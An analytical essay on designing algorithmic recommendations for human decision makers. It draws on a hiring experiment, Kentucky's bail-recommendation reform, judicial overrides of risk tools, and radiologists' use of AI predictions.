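In the hiring experiment, the method recommends hiring types D and E and rejecting type A, and it gives no advice on the other two types. This is the Triage algorithm, which scored 2.8 points below Complementary. If the assumption held and the data were precise, the chosen rule should have done at least as well as any other. The gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the method chooses the best option for each type from noisy averages, so it could have chosen wrongly even if the assumption were true.

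Comparing Predictive with Complementary gives a stronger test, though McLaughlin and Spiess don't use the comparison this way and the argument here is an inference from their totals. The two algorithms give the same advice on everyone except type E, a fifth of the applicants. If responses don't depend on the rule, the whole 5.4-point gap in accuracy must come from type E, where "not hire" would have to raise accuracy by about 27 points. The method should then have chosen "not hire" for type E by a wide margin, yet it chose "hire". Noise is unlikely to explain a discrepancy that large.

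So either subjects responded quite differently to the same advice under different rules, or the published choice for type E is a mistake. We can't tell which from the totals. A mistake is plausible because McLaughlin and Spiess also write that Complementary was "likely the optimal recommendation algorithm we could have implemented."

There is good reason to doubt the assumption anyway. A Sales applicant has a 75% chance of being good when Predictive recommends hiring him, but only a 50% chance when Triage does, because Triage no longer recommends hiring types B and C. Someone who understands the two rules should respond to them differently, and the subjects who understood their algorithm gained the most from the better designs.

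Other work also suggests that responses depend on the rule. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make financial decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. Everyone then received advice on two final decisions under the same rules. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 38.2% accepted this advice if the AI had always advised them earlier, and 53.3% if it had sometimes withheld advice. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The AI that always advised had also twice suggested another option to people whose first choice was good, which may have made some of the confident ones less willing to accept its advice. Still, the experiment makes it hard to assume that withholding advice in some cases doesn't change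 how people respond to it in others.

This matters for how a firm or court runs its trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to an algorithm the more often she sees its advice. A trial that shows her advice in half of her cases could underestimate the effect of showing it in all of them. It is safer to give each person a single rule for the whole trial, as McLaughlin and Spiess did, and then to test the chosen rule as a whole before adopting it.

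People's responses can vary with the recommendation rule and still be predictable. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, allow for people changing their beliefs and effort in response to an AI's predictions. In a fact-checking experiment, their method accurately predicted the performance of policies they had not used to build it. Under the best policy they found, the AI decides the cases it is confident about, and people decide the rest after seeing its prediction. Showing people that prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. For a firm that can automate some decisions, choosing which ones could matter more than improving the advice on the rest, but a court that must leave every decision to a judge doesn't have that option.

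## What the evidence from bail and medicine shows

McLaughlin and Spiess tested their ideas on people making hypothetical hiring decisions online. Other researchers have studied how judges and doctors respond to algorithms, and their results support some of the assumptions in the two papers and contradict others.

### Kentucky's release recommendations

The best evidence that a recommendation does more than inform comes from Kentucky. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (current version April 2025), Alex Albright of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis studied a change in the state's law. After an arrest, a court officer filled in a checklist about earlier convictions, missed court dates and the like, then phoned a judge. The officer could tell the judge whether the defendant scored as low, moderate or high risk. The judge took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant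 had to put up money to leave jail.

In June 2011 the state began recommending release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk, and it made no recommendation for those at high risk. The checklist stayed the same, so a judge who already used the risk levels learned nothing new about the defendant. She could still demand money if she gave the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

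Albright analyzed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the change, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, this share rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to high-risk defendants. Judges still overrode the recommendation in roughly half of the cases.

She then compared defendants just below the cut-off, whose 13 points on the checklist counted as moderate risk, with those just above it, whose 14 points counted as high risk. The two groups differed little. After the change, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release defendants just below the cut-off without money bail than those just above it. The gap had been 6.5 percentage points before the change, because those just below had a milder label and fewer felony convictions. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are an increase of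 about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants with 14 points who were released without money bail.

The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had ignored. Albright estimates that judges had used them in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for this, the recommendation itself added between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40%. Another check used people with no risk factors who faced only misdemeanor charges. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the label "low risk", but release without money bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

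The main weakness is that Albright has less than three months of data from before the change. But these results are hard to explain if recommendations only convey information.

### Penalty or cover

McLaughlin and Spiess's first model can explain the Kentucky result. In that model, a "release" recommendation increases the judge's loss from a needless jailing ($\Delta_I$). Albright's own explanation is that the recommendation reduces the judge's loss from a harmful release, because the judge can blame the state for it.

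Adding to the loss from a needless jailing can lead to exactly the same decisions as reducing the loss from a harmful release. With losses of 1 for a needless jailing and 3 for a harmful release, the judge's cut-off is 1/4, or 25%. Adding 2 to the first loss raises the cut-off to 3/6, and taking 2 off the second raises it to 1/2, so both give 50%. We therefore can't tell from data on bail decisions which change is at work.

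McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that only lenient mistakes are visible, so if judges want to avoid blame, cover is a more plausible explanation than a penalty. Albright also cites reports of New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. But Kentucky's judges may have felt that they should do what the legislature wanted, which would involve neither a penalty nor cover. In an abstract on the bank's website, Albright makes the safer claim that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions".

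The difference matters if judges were too cautious to begin with. Suppose the court counts a needless detention as a loss of 1 and a harmful release as a loss of 3, but a harmful release feels like a loss of 9 to a judge who fears bad press. She then jails defendants whose risk is above 10%, while the court wants a cut-off of 25%. If a "release" recommendation gives her cover that reduces her loss by 6, her cut-off rises to 25%. But if a harmful release after a "jail" recommendation adds a loss of 10, her cut-off falls to 5%, further from the court's.

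This also changes when the algorithm should withhold a recommendation. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, it should sometimes do so because a judge without a recommendation uses the right cut-off. An over-cautious judge without one keeps her cut-off at 10%. Her court should be slower to withhold "release" recommendations, because doing so also removes the cover they give her.

Kentucky's legislators evidently thought their judges were too strict. About 90% of cases qualified for the new recommendation, at a time when judges were releasing only 32% of those defendants without money bail. Albright measured bail decisions but not what the defendants did afterwards, so her results don't show whether the legislators were right and the recommendation improved decisions, or the judges were right and it led them to release people they should have held.

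There is also some evidence of a penalty for defying a "jail" recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election become much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and return to normal soon after. Pretrial misconduct hardly changes. A large $\Delta_{II}$ would produce this pattern, although a judge who feared any visible mistake before an election would also detain more people. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who went on to kill. Critics complained, among other things, that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

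A "release" recommendation may protect a judge from blame, while defying a "jail" recommendation may expose the same judge to a penalty. The 2022 model includes this penalty but not the protection from blame.

### When judges overrule the algorithm

In McLaughlin and Spiess's first model, a judge's overrulings improve decisions on average, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that they made decisions worse in one large mid-Atlantic city. The study compared each judge's results with what the city's algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Keeping the share the same matters because a judge who releases fewer people will see less misconduct even if she is bad at choosing whom to release.

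At the same release rates, the judges' overrulings raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than overruling it at random. The judges did often follow the algorithm's advice, as shown by the sharp fall in release rates at the score where it changed from release to detain.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so Angelova and colleagues attribute the difference to private information. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested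 for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that case had almost no bearing on the next defendant.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, gives the number of judges as 62, so the successful group is only about six people. Still, their results are good evidence that a judge can know something useful that the algorithm doesn't. The problem for the city is that all the other judges can overrule the algorithm too. In the terms of McLaughlin and Spiess's second paper, compliance varies across judges as well as cases. A designer who assumed that judges reject mostly bad advice would be wrong about most of them.

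The results were different in Dane County, Wisconsin. For *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores that comes with a recommendation on cash bail. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they didn't see the assessment and in 24.5% when they did.

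Both kinds of recommendation affected judges' decisions. By the published counts, when the tool recommended cash bail, showing judges the recommendation raised the share of cases in which they imposed it from 43% to 52%. When the tool recommended release without payment, showing them the recommendation lowered the share of defendants who had to pay from 15% to 11%. But judges' decisions were no more accurate with the tool.

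In the bail study, the tool made worse decisions than the judges. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%, and more of its decisions would have imposed bail needlessly. A large language model also did worse than the judges, but the study was first posted in 2024, so the model it tested is well behind current ones.

The studies are compatible because they tested different things. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges could pick out risky defendants better than the algorithm at the same release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as it stood, including its strict threshold. A tool can be good at ranking defendants by risk and still recommend cash bail too often. In Dane County, a designer who made judges follow the tool more closely would probably have made their decisions worse.

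### Hiding a protected trait

McLaughlin and Spiess argued in an earlier paper with Talia Gillis, *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, that keeping race out of an algorithm can backfire when a person makes the decision, even if some judges give race too much weight. *Fairness of Machine-Assisted Decisions*, a summary by Harvard's Center for Health Decision Science of a talk Spiess gave there, describes a model that compares two predictions. One averages over everyone with the same characteristics apart from group membership, and the other gives each group its own average.

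Suppose two groups of equal size both have a true risk of 20%, and the cut-off for jail is 25%. The judge wrongly believes that group B is 20 points riskier than group A. If the algorithm ignores group, she sees a score of 20% and takes it as the average of 10% for A and 30% for B. She releases everyone in A and jails everyone in B. If she sees a separate score for each group, both are 20%, so her belief no longer affects her estimates and she releases everyone. Either version of the algorithm would also have released everyone by itself.

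Spiess presented a stylized example and experimental data to show that leaving information out of a prediction may increase disparities. The separate scores help in this example because the judge has a false belief and is willing to correct it. They wouldn't help if she were harsher toward group B regardless of risk. A court would need to know which kind of bias its judges have before deciding what to hide from them.

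### Doctors who give the AI too little weight

The medical evidence fits the recommendation-dependence model even less well. In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) found that an AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but case information that the AI lacked did.

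The radiologists made two mistakes, the first of which was giving the AI's predictions too little weight. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition before anyone looks at the scan. The radiologist's own evidence puts the chance at 20%, and separate evidence from the AI puts it at 90%. Together they imply about 69%. If she gives the AI's evidence half the correct weight, her estimate is 43%, and she may send a sick patient home.

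The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own. If a radiologist and the AI both put the chance of disease at 80% because of the same shadow on the scan, the chance is still about 80%. A radiologist who starts from a 50% chance and counts the shadow twice will arrive at 94%.

Recommendation dependence can't explain either mistake, because it only makes people follow advice too much and assumes they combine information correctly. The model in the second paper can fit the radiologists' behavior, because it allows any level of compliance, however low, and any overlap between their information and the algorithm's. But it would fit almost any pattern of compliance, as long as advice doesn't push people toward the opposite decision. A hospital using this approach would measure how doctors respond to advice, but the model doesn't explain why they respond that way.

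If doctors underweight the AI because they misunderstand it, training might help. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless someone can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either the doctor or the AI, rather than to a doctor with AI assistance. McLaughlin and Spiess's designer doesn't have that choice, because the doctor always decides. The closest option is to withhold advice where the doctor does better alone, but this doesn't help when the AI is better and the doctor ignores it.

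An experiment may also leave out some of the pressure doctors face in a hospital, where they could be sued for ignoring the software. Albright quotes a school therapist who doubted that anyone could let a person go after an algorithm had rated them high risk. So a radiologist could give the AI too little weight in an experiment, where nothing is at stake for her, but defer to it too much in her actual work.

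### How much the doctor needs to know

As the AI improves, a doctor has to be more selective about overruling it. For example, an AI might correctly diagnose 80% of a hospital's hardest cases, while a physician gets 40% of them right.

Suppose a doctor would be right in 40% of cases on her own and an AI is right in 80%, with independent errors, and she sees the AI's diagnosis before giving hers. She would be right and the AI wrong in 8% of cases (0.4 × 0.2), and the AI would be right and she would be wrong in 48% (0.6 × 0.8). Even if she overrules the AI in every case in the 8%, her final diagnoses will be less accurate than the AI's if she also keeps her own diagnosis in more than one in six of the 48%.

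If $a$ is the AI's accuracy and $h$ is hers, she has to be more than

$$\frac{a/(1-a)}{h/(1-h)}$$

times as likely to insist when she is right as when the AI is right. Here this is 6. If the AI improved to 90%, it would be 13.5. Both figures would be higher still if cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for doctors too, as seems likely.

A doctor needs a good way to tell which cases she can judge better than the AI, but she doesn't need to be better on average. She is most likely to get this from private information, such as something she notices while examining the patient. But that information has to be strong enough to show her when the AI is wrong. A vague impression of the patient, like a judge's impression of a defendant, may only give her more reasons to overrule good advice.

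### Learning from outcomes nobody sees

McLaughlin and Spiess's method of learning from mistakes requires knowing how every case would have turned out. A court can see what released defendants do, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. Its records therefore show which releases were harmful but not which jailings were needless. An algorithm trained only on the visible mistakes would learn when to recommend jail but never when to recommend release.

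In medicine, the mistakes that go unnoticed are often failures to test. A test result shows whether the test was needed, but a disease in an untested patient may go undetected for years. A hospital that learned only from visible mistakes could recommend too few tests.

Angelova and colleagues address this problem by relying on the roughly random assignment of cases to judges in the city they studied. Judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the most lenient judges released people whom others would have detained. The researchers use these releases to estimate how all defendants in a given range of risk scores would have behaved if released. This works well only if some judges are lenient enough, because the researchers have to extrapolate to the defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained.

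Randomizing which cases come with advice is simpler. Suppose a court randomly gives judges advice on 1,000 defendants and no advice on another 1,000, and judges release 580 harmless people with advice and 600 without it. Each group should contain about the same number of harmless people, so judges with advice must have needlessly held about 20 more. Nobody knows who those people are or how many harmless people are in jail in total. Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning to compare judges with and without the tool.

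The same reasoning helps with McLaughlin and Spiess's proposal to randomize among recommendation rules. If the designer scores a harmless release as $c_I$, a harmful release as $-c_{II}$ and jail as zero, the rule with the highest average score also has the lowest average loss from mistakes. The court needs outcomes only for the people it released, though it must run the trial long enough to measure rare crimes.

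A trial also has to test how people interpret a missing recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess's examples withhold recommendations in medium-risk cases, but in Kentucky the cases without one were the riskiest. Judges there treated high-risk defendants almost the same as before, so they don't seem to have read the missing recommendation as a hint to be stricter. But they were already requiring money bail from about five in six defendants just above the cut-off, and they knew the risk level anyway. A doctor who usually sees a score has more to guess about when it is missing.
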